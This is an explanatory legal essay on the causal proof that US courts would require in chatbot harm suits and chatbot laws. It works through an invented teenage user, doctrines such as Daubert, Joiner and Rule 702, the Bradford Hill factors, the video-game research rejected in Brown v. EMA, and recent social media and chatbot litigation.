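# What Evidence of Chatbot Harm Would Meet the Causal Standards of Courts

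## What a court means by causation

Families in the United States are suing chatbot makers over suicides and other psychological harm. In November 2025, one law firm filed seven such suits in California against OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In January 2026, news broke that Character Technologies, which runs the companion app Character.AI, might settle several of the best-known cases. Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, lists causation among the questions that settlements leave open, noting that many factors influence a suicide. OpenAI has already made that argument in *Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of a sixteen-year-old brought after his death. The company disputes what caused his death, cites problems he already had, and says ChatGPT directed him more than 100 times to people or services that could help.

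Whether the company is right depends partly on facts about people and software and partly on law, because causation in an American court has several parts, and how much of it anyone has to prove depends on who is suing whom, and for what. The rules described here are American and vary somewhat from state to state. Courts in other countries divide causation differently.

An invented case helps keep the parts separate. Tess is sixteen and lives in California. For seven months she spends about three hours a night with Pally, a companion chatbot (one built to act as a friend or partner). Pally stores what she tells it and sends her messages when she stays away. In the eighth month a hospital admits her with severe depression. A doctor had treated her for anxiety when she was thirteen, and her parents separated that spring. Pally's maker advertises the app as "proven safe for teens."

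### Three kinds of case

Suppose that California's legislature responds to stories like this one by forbidding companion chatbots to profess love to minors. Pally's maker asks a federal judge to strike down the law under the First Amendment's protection of speech. If the judge finds that the law restricts protected speech because of its content, the law faces strict scrutiny, and the state must prove that it serves a compelling interest and is narrowly drawn to do so. California failed to meet this standard in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), which concerned a law on violent video games. The state would need evidence that the harm to minors in general is real, but nobody would have to prove anything about Tess in particular.

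A law that burdens speech only incidentally, or without regard to its content, faces intermediate scrutiny. The state still has to point to a real harm, but judges give the legislature more room to infer from incomplete evidence. If a chatbot's output is not speech, the state needs little more than a rational reason for its law. Whether the output is speech is unsettled. Calvert reports that in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Judge Anne Conway was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at an early stage of the case. Calvert thinks the First Amendment does protect it.

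In her own suit for damages, Tess must prove her claim by a preponderance of the evidence, which means the jury has to believe that it is more likely true than not. She must show that Pally's maker was at fault (for example, careless in designing the app or liable for a defective product) and that the fault caused her illness. The maker can raise the First Amendment as a defence here too, and Calvert expects that defence to defeat most such claims if chatbot output counts as protected speech.

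The third possibility is that California's attorney general sues over the advertisement. Consumer protection statutes differ, but a deception claim centers on a statement likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. The state must prove its case, normally by a preponderance of the evidence, but it usually need not show that anyone fell ill to obtain penalties or an order to stop the advertising. A lack of research helps the state, because if no one has tested whether Pally is safe for teenagers, "proven" is false whether or not the app harms them. The state needs causal proof if it wants more. To win refunds, it generally has to connect the statement to what people paid. To show that a practice is unfair rather than deceptive, under the federal statute that many states follow, it has to prove that the practice causes substantial injury or is likely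 to.

So the same thin research could sink the state's law, sink Tess's suit and leave the advertising case standing.

### What Tess has to prove

The suit for damages has the strictest causal requirements, which lawyers divide into general and specific causation. General causation is whether a product can cause a type of harm in a population or part of one. Specific causation is whether it caused this particular person's harm. Courts developed the distinction in suits over drugs and chemicals, and they have come to define general causation narrowly. *In re Baby Food Products Liability Litigation* (2026), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, concerned lead and arsenic in baby food. The judge required proof that the defendants' products could cause the children's specific conditions, autism and ADHD, rather than just damage to the nervous system in general, and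 could do so at levels of exposure that people might realistically have had. By that standard, Tess's experts would have to show that using an app like Pally for about three hours a night can cause severe depression, not just that heavy chatbot use is bad for teenagers.

To decide specific causation, a court starts with the but-for test: would the harm have happened without the defendant's conduct? *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter of the manual on science that federal judges use, describes a but-for cause as a necessary link in the chain of events that led to the harm. It also gives the standard example of a case where the test fails, in which two fires, each big enough to destroy a house, reach it at the same time. Neither fire is a but-for cause, since the other would have burned the house down anyway, but it would be absurd to conclude that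 neither caused the harm.

Partly for that reason, many states, including California, use the substantial factor test, under which the conduct must contribute in a real way to the harm but need not be the only or main cause. In the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2025), Judge Carolyn Kuhl applied the test to apps. A company may be liable if it was negligent in designing or operating its platform and the design or operation was a substantial factor in the injury. For Tess, this test is easier to meet than but-for causation in one respect, because she need not show that Pally mattered more than her parents' separation. But under California's standard jury instruction, conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it, except in cases like the two fires, so Tess still has to persuade the jury that she would have stayed out of hospital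 without Pally.

Courts also require proximate cause, which is mostly about where legal responsibility ends. A but-for cause can be too remote to create liability. Tess would never have met Pally if her aunt hadn't given her a phone, for example, but that doesn't make the aunt liable. Courts commonly look at whether the harm was a foreseeable result of the careless conduct, and whether some later, independent act broke the chain of causation. The second question matters more in the real cases that involve a death, because judges long treated suicide, with exceptions, as an act that broke the chain.

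Epidemiology, the study of disease in populations, cannot directly show that a general risk caused one person's illness. Green and colleagues explain that courts use relative risk (RR) to make this connection. Relative risk is the rate of a harm among exposed people divided by the rate among comparable unexposed people. In a hypothetical example, 2 in 100 teenagers who never use a companion chatbot develop severe depression each year, compared with 5 in 100 among comparable heavy users. The relative risk is 2.5. If the difference is causal, two of those five heavy users would have become depressed anyway and three would not, so the chance that the app caused any one of the five cases is 3/5. In general, this probability is (RR − 1)/RR, which exceeds one half when the relative risk exceeds 2. Some courts therefore treat a doubled risk as enough for a jury to find specific causation, while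 others treat it as a minimum.

The arithmetic works only if the plaintiff resembles the people in the study, the exposure did not merely bring forward an illness that was coming anyway, and the exposure does not interact with another cause. Green and colleagues cite an example that bears on chatbots in particular: an average relative risk of 1.5 could hide a fivefold risk in a tenth of the population and almost no increase in everyone else. If Tess's earlier anxiety puts her in that tenth, a jury can learn very little about her risk from the average. A few courts have let plaintiffs proceed with a relative risk below 2 when they also had evidence about their own case, such as proof that ruled out a competing cause.

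### The judge as gatekeeper

A jury will hear almost all of this from experts rather than from Tess, and a judge first decides whether those experts may testify. In federal court the judge's role dates from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a suit over birth defects and a drug for morning sickness. The Supreme Court abandoned an older test, which required scientific evidence to have "general acceptance" in its field, and told trial judges to make sure that expert testimony is relevant and reliable. Judges still consider general acceptance, along with factors such as whether the theory can be and has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, and what its error rate is. Federal appeals judges in California also consider whether the expert's opinion grew out of research done independently of the lawsuit.

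In *Daubert*, the U.S. Supreme Court told judges to evaluate experts' methods, not their conclusions. Four years later, in *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997), it allowed them to also consider whether the data supported the conclusions. Robert Joiner, a Georgia electrician, developed lung cancer after working with his hands and arms in transformer fluid contaminated with PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals. He had also smoked for about eight years. His experts relied on studies of infant mice that were injected with massive doses and developed a different cancer, and on four studies of exposed people. In the first, the researchers declined to blame PCBs; in the second, the excess of deaths was not statistically significant; the third did not mention PCBs; and in the fourth, the subjects had also swallowed toxic rice oil. The trial judge excluded the experts' testimony, and the Supreme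 Court upheld the exclusion, holding that a judge may find "simply too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion proffered."

The greatest risk for a chatbot plaintiff is that a court will find, as in *General Electric v. Joiner*, too great a gap between the expert's data and conclusion. In *Joiner*, the experts relied partly on studies of infant mice to argue that PCBs had contributed to a man's lung cancer. If Tess's expert relied on a four-week experiment on loneliness in adults to draw conclusions about severe depression in a sixteen-year-old girl after seven months, the defence could reasonably raise the same objection.

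Justice Stevens, who dissented from this part of the ruling, objected that Joiner's experts had never claimed that any single study was enough. They had weighed all the studies together, as the Environmental Protection Agency does, while the trial judge rejected them one at a time. Stevens also noted that the Court had not said it would be an error to admit such testimony. Appeals courts review these rulings only for abuse of discretion, so two trial judges could reach opposite results on the same chatbot studies and both be upheld.

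Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, amended on 1 December 2023, governs expert testimony. The side offering an expert must now show the judge that "it is more likely than not" that the testimony will help the jury, that it rests on sufficient facts or data, that it comes from reliable principles and methods, and that the opinion reflects a reliable application of them to the case. Most of these requirements were already in the rule, but the amendment added the standard of proof to the text. Capra (2024), the reporter to the committee that drafted the amendment, writes in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* that many judges had been leaving a weak factual basis or a misapplied method for the jury to weigh, although the rule made a sufficient basis and a reliable application conditions of admission. Under the new wording on application, judges must also exclude an opinion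 that overstates what the method can support. In 2025 the federal appeals court for the western states concluded in *Engilis v. Monsanto* that there is therefore no presumption in favour of admission.

California state courts follow *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California*, a 2012 decision about a dental implant company's lost profits. Judges exclude an expert's opinion if it rests on material experts may not reasonably rely on, if the material does not support the expert's reasons, or if it is speculative. This resembles Rule 702, but California's appeals courts have stressed the limits of the state test. In *Garner v. BNSF Railway* (2024), a trial judge had excluded three experts who blamed diesel exhaust for a railway worker's lymphoma, because no study had linked the two. The appeals court reversed, holding that an expert may draw a conclusion no publication has stated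 and that some analytical gap is inevitable where evidence is scarce. In *Onglyza Product Cases* (2023), however, another appeals court upheld the exclusion of an expert who had based his opinion on one clinical trial whose own investigators had warned that the finding might be a false positive.

Because research on chatbot harm is young, the difference between California and federal courts could decide the case. Tess's lawyers would rather rely on *Garner* in a California court than argue against *Engilis* in a federal one.

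### Admissible, sufficient, persuasive

Evidence can be admissible and still fail to prove a claim. In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court assumed that some admissible evidence would be "shaky" and left it to cross-examination and contrary evidence to expose it. The Court also noted that a judge can still end a case, by summary judgment before trial or during the trial itself, if the admitted evidence would not allow a reasonable juror to find the claim more likely true than not.

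A sound survey showing that teenagers who use companion chatbots heavily report more symptoms of depression would be admissible in Tess's case, because it is relevant and uses standard methods, and an expert could discuss it. On its own, it would almost certainly be insufficient, since it can't show whether the heavy use or the depression came first and contains nothing about Tess. If she also offers a study that follows teenagers over time, her chat logs, and a psychiatrist who has considered the separation and the earlier anxiety and can explain why they don't account for her illness, a judge may well find enough evidence to send the case to a jury. The jury could still believe the company's psychiatrist instead.

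News reports often confuse these stages. A ruling that lets experts testify is not a finding that a product is harmful. A verdict for one plaintiff means that one jury found her evidence more convincing than the other side's, not that scientists agree.

### The Bradford Hill factors

Experts on general causation usually begin with a study that finds an association, meaning more illness among exposed people than among others. Chance, bias or some third factor might explain it. To argue that cause and effect explains it better, experts usually use the method from *The Environment and Disease*, a 1965 address to doctors by the statistician Austin Bradford Hill. It describes nine things to consider before calling an association causal. Hill and Richard Doll had already linked smoking to lung cancer, and Hill drew many of his examples from smoking.

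Hill put *strength* first. Smokers died of lung cancer at nine or ten times the rate of non-smokers, and any hidden factor that could explain so large a gap should be easy to spot. They died of coronary thrombosis at no more than twice the rate, and Hill accepted that diet or lack of exercise might explain that difference. *Consistency* means that different people, in different places and by different methods, keep finding the same thing. Using different methods matters most, because ten surveys that all rely on teenagers' memory of their own screen time share the same weakness, and the tenth adds little to the first.

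*Specificity* means that an exposure is associated with one disease and no others. Among about a thousand Welsh nickel refiners, sixteen died of lung cancer over ten years where Hill expected one, and eleven died of nasal cancer where he expected a fraction of one. Deaths from other causes occurred at ordinary rates. Hill warned against relying on this factor because most diseases have several causes, as depression does.

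The fourth consideration, *temporality*, requires that the exposure come before the harm, and it is the only one a causal claim cannot do without. Hill's question, "which is the cart and which the horse?", is hard to answer for chatbots. A girl may turn to Pally because she is already becoming depressed, and a survey that measures use and mood on the same day will show the same result whether the depression or the chatbot use came first.

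*Biological gradient* is Hill's name for dose-response. Among the doctors he and Doll studied, yearly deaths from lung cancer per thousand rose from 0.07 in non-smokers to 0.57, 1.39 and 2.27 in progressively heavier smokers. Green and colleagues call such a pattern strong but not essential evidence, because some agents have no effect below a threshold. *Plausibility* means a believable mechanism. Hill did not insist on it, because what seems plausible depends on what people know at the time. In the nineteenth century, for example, a prize-winning essayist thought it absurd to blame typhus on vermin. *Coherence* means that the causal story doesn't conflict with the known facts. Lung cancer, for instance, had risen as smoking had. If apps like Pally put many teenagers in hospital, admissions should have risen among the groups that use them, and the lack of a rise would need to be explained.

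Hill's *experiment* can be as simple as taking the exposure away. The Welsh refinery changed its process in 1923, and no man who started work there afterwards developed nasal cancer. The chatbot equivalent would be a company switching off a feature and checking what happens to its users. Hill's last consideration is *analogy*. After thalidomide, doctors were right to accept weaker evidence of harm from another drug in pregnancy. Plaintiffs will compare chatbots to social media, and defendants will reply that a conversation is very different from a feed of strangers' videos.

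The list in the judges' manual differs a little from Hill's. For example, it drops analogy and adds the consideration of alternative explanations. Neither list comes with a scoring system. Hill said that none of his nine factors could be required "as a sine qua non," and Green and colleagues write that no formula or minimum number exists. Judges therefore look at how an expert used the factors. The *Onglyza* court accepted the method but found fault with the expert's handling of six of the nine. The factors are for interpreting an association that studies have already found, a condition that an expert on chatbots could easily fail to meet. Several courts have rejected experts who applied the factors to a suspicion.

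### Why courts do not insist on a randomised trial

A randomised trial, in which chance decides who is exposed, addresses most of these problems because the two groups differ only by luck. Green and colleagues call it the gold standard. Courts don't require one to prove harm, first because it would be unethical for researchers to knowingly expose people to something they suspect is toxic. The National Academies' *Prologue to the Reference Guide on Exposure Science and Exposure Assessment* (2025), from the newest edition of the same manual, makes one exception, for trials of drugs whose likely benefits outweigh their risks. Otherwise, epidemiologists observe people rather than experiment on them, so a court that required a trial could not have held that cigarettes cause cancer.

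Chatbots fit this reasoning imperfectly. Their makers offer them as useful, as drug companies do with drugs, and clinical trials revealed the heart risks of the painkillers Vioxx and Celebrex. Researchers could in principle assign willing adults to use a chatbot or go without, or pay heavy users to stop. But no ethics board would let them give Pally to depressed sixteen-year-olds to see how many were hospitalized. A defendant can fairly ask why nobody has run the trials that are possible, and a jury may wonder too.

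The gravest harms are also rare, so a trial would need to be very large to detect them. If a harm happens to 1 teenager in 10,000 each year and a chatbot doubles that rate, a one-year trial would need about 235,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the increase by the usual statistical conventions.

Courts and scientists also use different standards of proof. Scientists can wait, and often do, until several teams have replicated a result before they use the word "cause." A court has to decide the case in front of it on a balance of probabilities, using the evidence that exists. The *Garner* court quoted an earlier ruling that the first victims of a new toxic product should not lose their day in court because the medical literature is unfinished. Federal judges applying the amended Rule 702 are less willing to excuse unfinished literature, and the plaintiff bears the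 consequences of the gaps.

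## Why the research on violent video games failed in Brown v. EMA

California lost *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* in the U.S. Supreme Court in June 2011, even though psychologists had been studying violent video games for about 25 years. They had run experiments and surveys and followed children over time, and several medical associations agreed with them that the games did harm. Research on chatbots is only a few years old, so a state that restricts what chatbots may tell minors will probably have less evidence than California had.

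### The law and the studies

In 2005, California passed a law that barred shops from selling or renting violent games to anyone under 18, with fines of up to $1,000. Justia's copy of the justices' opinions, *Brown, et al. v. Entertainment Merchants Assn. et al* (2011), gives the law's definition of a violent game. The player had to be able to kill, maim, dismember or sexually assault an image of a human being, and the game had to appeal to a "deviant or morbid interest" of minors, offend community standards of what suits them, and lack serious value for them. The legislature adapted most of this from the Supreme Court's test for obscenity. The games industry sued and a federal judge blocked the law before it took effect, so no one could test whether it made children less aggressive.

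The state relied mainly on Craig Anderson, a psychologist at Iowa State University, and a few other researchers. In their laboratory experiments, they randomly assigned people to play a violent or a non-violent game for a short time and then measured aggression. They couldn't let participants hit each other, so they used substitutes for physical aggression. In one, the participant competes in a test of reaction speed, usually against an opponent who doesn't exist, and chooses the volume or length of the noise the loser will hear. In another, the participant fills in the missing letter in words such as "explo_e", and the researchers count how often the answer is "explode" rather than "explore".

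Other studies dealt with behaviour outside the laboratory. Researchers surveyed teenagers about which games they played and how often they got into fights, and in longitudinal studies they asked such questions at least twice. In 2008 Anderson and colleagues reported on about 1,600 children and teenagers in Japan and the United States whom they had followed for three to six months. Those who played more violent games at the start were more physically aggressive at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for sex and initial aggression.

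### How large the effects were

Researchers in this field usually report effect sizes as a correlation, *r*, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they move together perfectly. In a 2010 meta-analysis, Anderson and colleagues pooled studies with more than 130,000 participants in total and found an average correlation of about 0.19 between violent games and aggressive behaviour. Estimates were often nearer 0.15 when researchers adjusted for other factors.

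Squaring *r* gives the share of the variance in one measure that the other accounts for. When *r* is 0.15, the square is 0.0225, so differences in violent play would account for 2.25% of the differences in aggression between people.

This small share of variance is a poor guide to how much the effect matters. If half of a group plays violent games and half does not, a correlation of 0.15 means that the players' average aggression is about 0.3 standard deviations higher. If aggression follows a bell curve, about 2.2% of players would exceed the level that only 1% of non-players exceed. That is a relative risk above 2, which some courts look for as proof of specific causation. The calculation assumes that games cause the whole difference, that they shift everyone equally, and that the top of the scale corresponds to real violence. Nobody could establish the last assumption by using blasts of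 noise to measure aggression. So *r* = 0.15 did not by itself disqualify the research, and the value of a chatbot study with a similar figure would depend on what the researchers had measured.

### The Court's objections

Seven of the nine justices voted to strike down the law, five of them in a majority opinion by Justice Antonin Scalia. He started with California's acknowledgment that it could not show a direct causal link between violent games and harm to minors.

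Scalia then adopted the appeals court's complaint that nearly all the research was "based on correlation, not evidence of causation." This was unfair to the experiments, which used random assignment to tell the two apart. But the experiments showed that violent games caused players to do things like give louder noise blasts a few minutes later. The surveys and longitudinal studies dealt with fights, which a state has good reason to prevent, but they couldn't rule out that aggressive children seek out violent games. California therefore had causal evidence only for trivial outcomes, and little to connect them to the serious ones in the correlational studies. Scalia seems to have misunderstood the noise test (he wrote of children "making louder noises"), but he was right that a state has no compelling interest in how people fill in the blank in "explo_e".

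He also endorsed the appeals court's finding of "significant, admitted flaws in methodology," without listing them. A later critic, the psychologist Malte Elson, counted more than 150 ways of scoring the noise test in 130 publications, so a researcher who finds nothing with one score can easily try another.

The most damaging evidence came from Anderson's own testimony in a similar lawsuit. He had said that the effects of violent games were "about the same" as those of violence on television, and agreed that researchers had found the same effects with Bugs Bunny cartoons, with Sonic the Hedgehog (a game rated suitable for all ages) and even with a picture of a gun. This might support a general theory of how violent images affect people, but it badly hurt California's case because the state did not restrict cartoons, mild games or pictures of guns. Scalia called the law "wildly underinclusive"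 and thought that was enough to defeat it, so better studies might not have saved it. The law also let children have any game that a parent, or an aunt or uncle, was willing to buy for them, which he thought an odd way to treat something supposedly dangerous.

California argued that it didn't need proof of harm because its legislature could make a prediction from competing psychological studies. It relied on *Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC* (1994), a case about a federal law that made cable companies carry local television stations. Congress had predicted that many stations would otherwise be in financial trouble, and the Supreme Court said that judges should give such predictions substantial deference. Scalia rejected California's argument because the cable law was content-neutral and faced only intermediate scrutiny. A state that restricts speech for its content "bears the risk of uncertainty,"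 he wrote, and "ambiguous proof will not suffice."

### Alito and Breyer

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, voted against the law only because he found its definition too vague. He thought the majority was much too sure of itself on the science. He compared someone who reads about the axe murder in *Crime and Punishment* with a player who raises the axe, brings it down and hears the victim cry out. Scalia thought all literature is interactive and that choose-your-own-adventure books had let children decide the plot since 1969. Alito also feared that states would now need evidence that "may not be realistically obtainable."

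Alito's argument that games might differ from older media fits chatbots better than it fitted games. The designers of a game in 2011 wrote the same scenes for every player, while a companion chatbot such as the invented Pally composes its replies for one girl, partly from what she has told it about her life. But a different experience need not have a different effect, and Alito had little evidence that it did. One experiment from 2008 found that children were more aggressive after playing a violent game than after watching one, but Anderson's testimony about television was evidence against a difference. Scalia replied that if Alito was unsure whether games differed from other media, the state had not met its burden of proof, and on the question of burden that reply is hard to answer.

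Justice Stephen Breyer would have upheld the law. He cited experiments, longitudinal studies, brain imaging and meta-analyses, and the Supreme Court's library helped him compile two lists of peer-reviewed articles, one for the hypothesis that violent games harm children and one against it. He admitted that he lacked the expertise to say who was right. He chose to defer to the legislature because associations of paediatricians, psychologists and psychiatrists had reviewed the research and agreed with the legislators.

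Breyer's list of supporting articles is weaker evidence than its length suggests. It includes meta-analyses alongside studies that they pooled, two papers from the same dispute in one journal, and papers on only distantly related outcomes, such as blood pressure and the recognition of facial expressions. Many share authors and methods, so they add less support than is needed to meet Hill's consistency factor. Most were also outside the trial record, as Scalia noted, and no lawyer had questioned a witness about them. The professional associations were not a reliable guide either. Six of them said in 2000 that more than 1,000 studies pointed to a causal connection between media violence and aggression in some children, but the psychologist Jonathan Freedman searched for the studies and found only about 200. Breyer had a stronger point when he asked why five judges should settle a scientific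 dispute that they were no better qualified to judge than he was. The majority answered that they didn't have to settle it, because an unresolved dispute counts against the state in a case about speech.

### Earlier rulings and later research

Such laws had often failed in court before 2011, and Scalia listed seven cases in which courts had rejected the research. In one, *American Amusement Machine Association v. Kendrick* (2001), Judge Richard Posner blocked an Indianapolis ordinance on violent arcade games. He noted that the studies had not found that a game ever caused anyone to commit a violent act, as opposed to feeling aggressive, and that nothing showed that the games studied were like those in the city's arcades. The second problem will recur with chatbots because companies often replace a model before researchers publish a study of it.

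Private plaintiffs also lost. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), a 14-year-old had shot and killed three girls at a Kentucky school, and their parents sued companies whose games, film and websites he had used. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, upheld the dismissal, reasoning that the companies could not have foreseen the murders and that the boy's own decision to kill broke the chain of causation. Because the case ended on the pleadings, no court weighed the evidence about whether the games had affected him.

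Later research has mostly supported the doubts about the experiments. Joseph Hilgard and colleagues reanalysed Anderson's meta-analysis in 2017 and found signs that experiments with positive results were more likely to be published. After they corrected for this, the effect on aggressive behaviour in experiments was very small. In 2019 Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein published a preregistered study, meaning they had fixed their hypotheses and analysis before seeing the data. They surveyed about 1,000 British 14- and 15-year-olds, measured each game's violence by its official rating rather than the teenagers' opinions, and asked parents or carers about the teenagers' aggressive behaviour. They found no association between playing violent games and aggressive behaviour.

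The longitudinal evidence is less one-sided. Anna Prescott and colleagues pooled 24 longitudinal studies in 2018, with more than 17,000 participants, and found that playing violent games predicted later physical aggression with a standardised coefficient of about 0.11, or 0.08 after all available adjustments. Aaron Drummond and colleagues pooled 28 studies in 2020, found a coefficient of about 0.06, and judged it too small to matter. The two teams disagree mainly about whether an effect this size matters. The studies available ten years after the case were better than those California had, but they would have weakened its argument. Neither estimate shows that games cause serious violence.

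### What a chatbot law would have to prove

States are regulating chatbots without waiting for the research. By June 2026, 11 had passed laws on consumer chatbots (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Chatbot laws*). California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires companies to monitor chats for signs of suicidal thinking, take steps to prevent users from harming themselves, and give minors regular reminders (CalMatters, 2025). Similar laws in Oregon and Washington take effect on 1 January 2027 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The Rest of the West*). In September 2026 California enacted a package of laws that includes limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

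No published ruling appears to have tested any of these laws. The nearest cases concern other kinds of AI law. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* describes a First Amendment challenge to a law on algorithmic discrimination, and Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* covers a judge's refusal to halt a ban on software that makes sexualized images of people. Neither case depends on whether talking with a chatbot harms children. The best guide to how courts would handle that question is their rulings on state social media laws, assuming courts treat chatbot output as at least partly speech.

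Restrictions on minors' access to sexual material are the easiest for a state to defend. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites check their visitors' ages. Minors have no right to material that is obscene for them, and the six justices in the majority regarded the burden on adults as incidental, so they applied intermediate scrutiny. Texas did not have to prove with studies that pornography harms children, because the Court had held in 1968 that states may keep it from them. A state can cite the same history to defend the part of SB 243 that requires companies to keep their chatbots from producing sexually explicit images for known minors.

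*Brown* and strict scrutiny probably apply to a rule against romantic talk, because a declaration of love isn't obscene and whether a chatbot breaks the rule depends on what it tells the user. Washington's law restricts "manipulative engagement techniques" for minors, and IAPP's *A view from DC* gives "mimicking romantic partnership" as an example. That resembles the invented law in Pally's case, which forbids chatbots to profess love to minors. To defend its restriction, Washington would need evidence that simulated romance harms minors, since evidence that heavy chatbot use harms them would support a different law. It would also have to explain why it leaves romance novels and dating games alone. The state could repeat Alito's argument and reply that a novel doesn't answer back or message a girl when she stops reading, but this time it should bring data, ideally from a comparison of the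 same chatbot with and without the romance.

A careless exemption can make a seemingly neutral time limit depend on content. Kalau (2026) reports in *A federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of Virginia's one-hour default limit* that a federal judge issued a preliminary ruling on 27 February 2026 blocking Virginia's default limit of one hour a day on social media for under-16s. Ohio's parental consent law has such an exemption, for sites where users only comment on news stories or review products, and judges concluded that a law that favours news is based on content. SB 243 has a similar weakness. It exempts video game characters only if they can't discuss topics such as mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, and a company could argue that this makes the whole statute depend on subject matter.

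Compulsory notices raise a separate problem because the First Amendment also limits what a state can make a company say. States have the most freedom to require statements that are factual and uncontroversial. "You are talking to an AI" easily qualifies, but a warning that chatbots damage teenagers' mental health would qualify only if the science were settled. A court has blocked Colorado's warnings for young users of social media, as NetChoice (2026), a trade association of internet companies, points out in its challenge to a Minnesota law. *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) reports that the association also sued over New York's warnings on 13 November 2026.

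One recent opinion suggests that a state could now win under strict scrutiny with evidence not much better than California's. In the Sixth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026), a divided panel reversed a judgment against an Ohio law that requires a parent's consent before a child under 16 can open a social media account. Judge Eric Clay applied strict scrutiny and found that the law satisfied it. Ohio had cited the Surgeon General and researchers who linked social media to depression and body dysmorphia, which are far more serious than the loud noises in California's studies. Clay conceded that much of Ohio's evidence showed only correlation, but he thought the link "neither novel nor implausible" and noted that NetChoice had offered no evidence that other media had the same effects.

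This is hard to reconcile with *Brown*, in which the state bore the risk of uncertainty. Clay in effect shifted some of that risk to the companies by counting their silence about other media against them. The evidence was also untested, because both sides had agreed to skip discovery, the stage at which lawyers can question the other side's experts under oath. *Netchoice stories* (Masnick and Gellis) criticizes the opinion for leaving out substantial contrary research. *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal* (Calvert, 2026) calls for a higher court to overturn the decision.

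Clay also spoke only for himself on this point. Judge Alice Batchelder agreed with the result because she thought NetChoice had not made the showing needed to strike down an entire law, which requires weighing the law's unlawful applications against its lawful ones. Judge Kevin Ritz dissented. He didn't doubt that social media can harm minors, but he saw no reason to think that a single act of consent would prevent depression when the child can then scroll unsupervised for years. A chatbot law that gives children access once their parents consent would face the same objection. Parental tools may fare better. MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026) reported that in June 2026 a judge blocked Nebraska's rules on age checks and consent but left in place a dashboard for parents.

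### If intermediate scrutiny applies

A state has a much better chance of defending a law if it can persuade a judge that the law regulates how a chatbot operates rather than the content of its replies. A cap on session length with no exemptions by topic might qualify, and so might a ban on unprompted messages at night. The Eleventh Circuit took roughly this view of Florida's limits on social media accounts in November 2025, when it let the state enforce them during an appeal.

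Under intermediate scrutiny, the state still bears the burden of proof. *Turner* requires it to show that the harm is "real, not merely conjectural" and that the law will reduce it in a direct and material way. But the state can win despite some doubt, because the court asks whether the legislature drew reasonable inferences from substantial evidence. If one good review of the chatbot research finds harm and another finds none, a legislature may reasonably believe the first. Under strict scrutiny, the same disagreement would probably defeat the law. California might well have won with Anderson's studies if it had found a content-neutral rule that they supported.

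Substantial evidence still means more than worried testimony at a hearing. In the cable case, the Supreme Court first sent the dispute back because the record contained too little evidence. It upheld the law in 1997, by five votes to four, only after another 18 months of fact-finding. A state defending a chatbot law would need studies of minors, on products similar to those it regulates, with an outcome such as diagnosed depression or lost sleep. It would also need some reason to expect its remedy to work. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) shows that some states require reminders for minors every three hours and others every hour. A judge could fairly ask each of these states whether the reminders lead lonely teenagers to log off.

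## How the evidence against social media companies reached juries

Private plaintiffs have done better against social media companies than California did against the makers of violent games. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for a young woman's mental health problems and awarded her $6 million. The research behind her case was not clearly stronger than that in *Brown*, and some of the correlations were smaller. But she did not have to satisfy strict scrutiny, and the judge had left most of the scientific disputes to the jury.

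Her suit was one of thousands. Courts group similar suits into coordinated proceedings, in which one judge handles them before trial, and then hold a few bellwether trials to show how the rest may go. Judge Carolyn Kuhl runs the California state proceeding in Los Angeles, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers runs the federal one in the Northern District of California. The defendants in both are Meta (Facebook and Instagram), Snap (Snapchat), ByteDance (TikTok) and Google (YouTube).

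The plaintiffs must work around Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that generally protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. A girl who develops an eating disorder after watching dieting videos on Instagram usually can't win damages from the company for hosting them. So the plaintiffs blame design features, such as endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications, counts of likes, and filters that alter faces. This gets them past Section 230 but makes causation harder to prove, because they need evidence that the design itself harms teenagers, and most researchers have studied social media as a whole.

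### What the experts relied on

The companies asked Kuhl to exclude all eleven of the plaintiffs' experts on general causation. She admitted ten of them in her Los Angeles County Superior Court ruling of 22 September 2025.

Most of the ten experts had reviewed published research rather than run new studies for the lawsuit. Gary Goldfield gathered the meta-analyses from the previous five years, then applied the nine Bradford Hill factors. Jean Twenge, a psychologist at San Diego State University, combined trends over time, correlational studies, longitudinal studies and experiments. In the experiments, people randomly assigned to give up or cut down on social media for at least two weeks became less lonely and less depressed. Twenge also argued that no other explanation fitted the rise in adolescent depression since the early 2010s nearly as well as social media did.

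Eva Telzer, a neuroscientist at the University of North Carolina, relied partly on brain imaging. In a 2023 study she co-wrote, brain activity suggested that teenagers who habitually checked social media became more sensitive over time to the prospect of approval or disapproval from others, while those who checked less often became less sensitive. The researchers did not assign anyone to check more or less, and a change in brain activity is not an illness, so the study is better evidence for a mechanism than for harm.

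Dimitri Christakis, a paediatrician who edits the journal *JAMA Pediatrics*, cited a government survey of American high school students. Frequent users of social media had a 35% higher risk of persistent sadness and a 21% higher risk of seriously considering suicide. He acknowledged that someone could credibly argue that sadness leads to social media use, rather than the reverse, but he thought it more likely that each contributes to the other.

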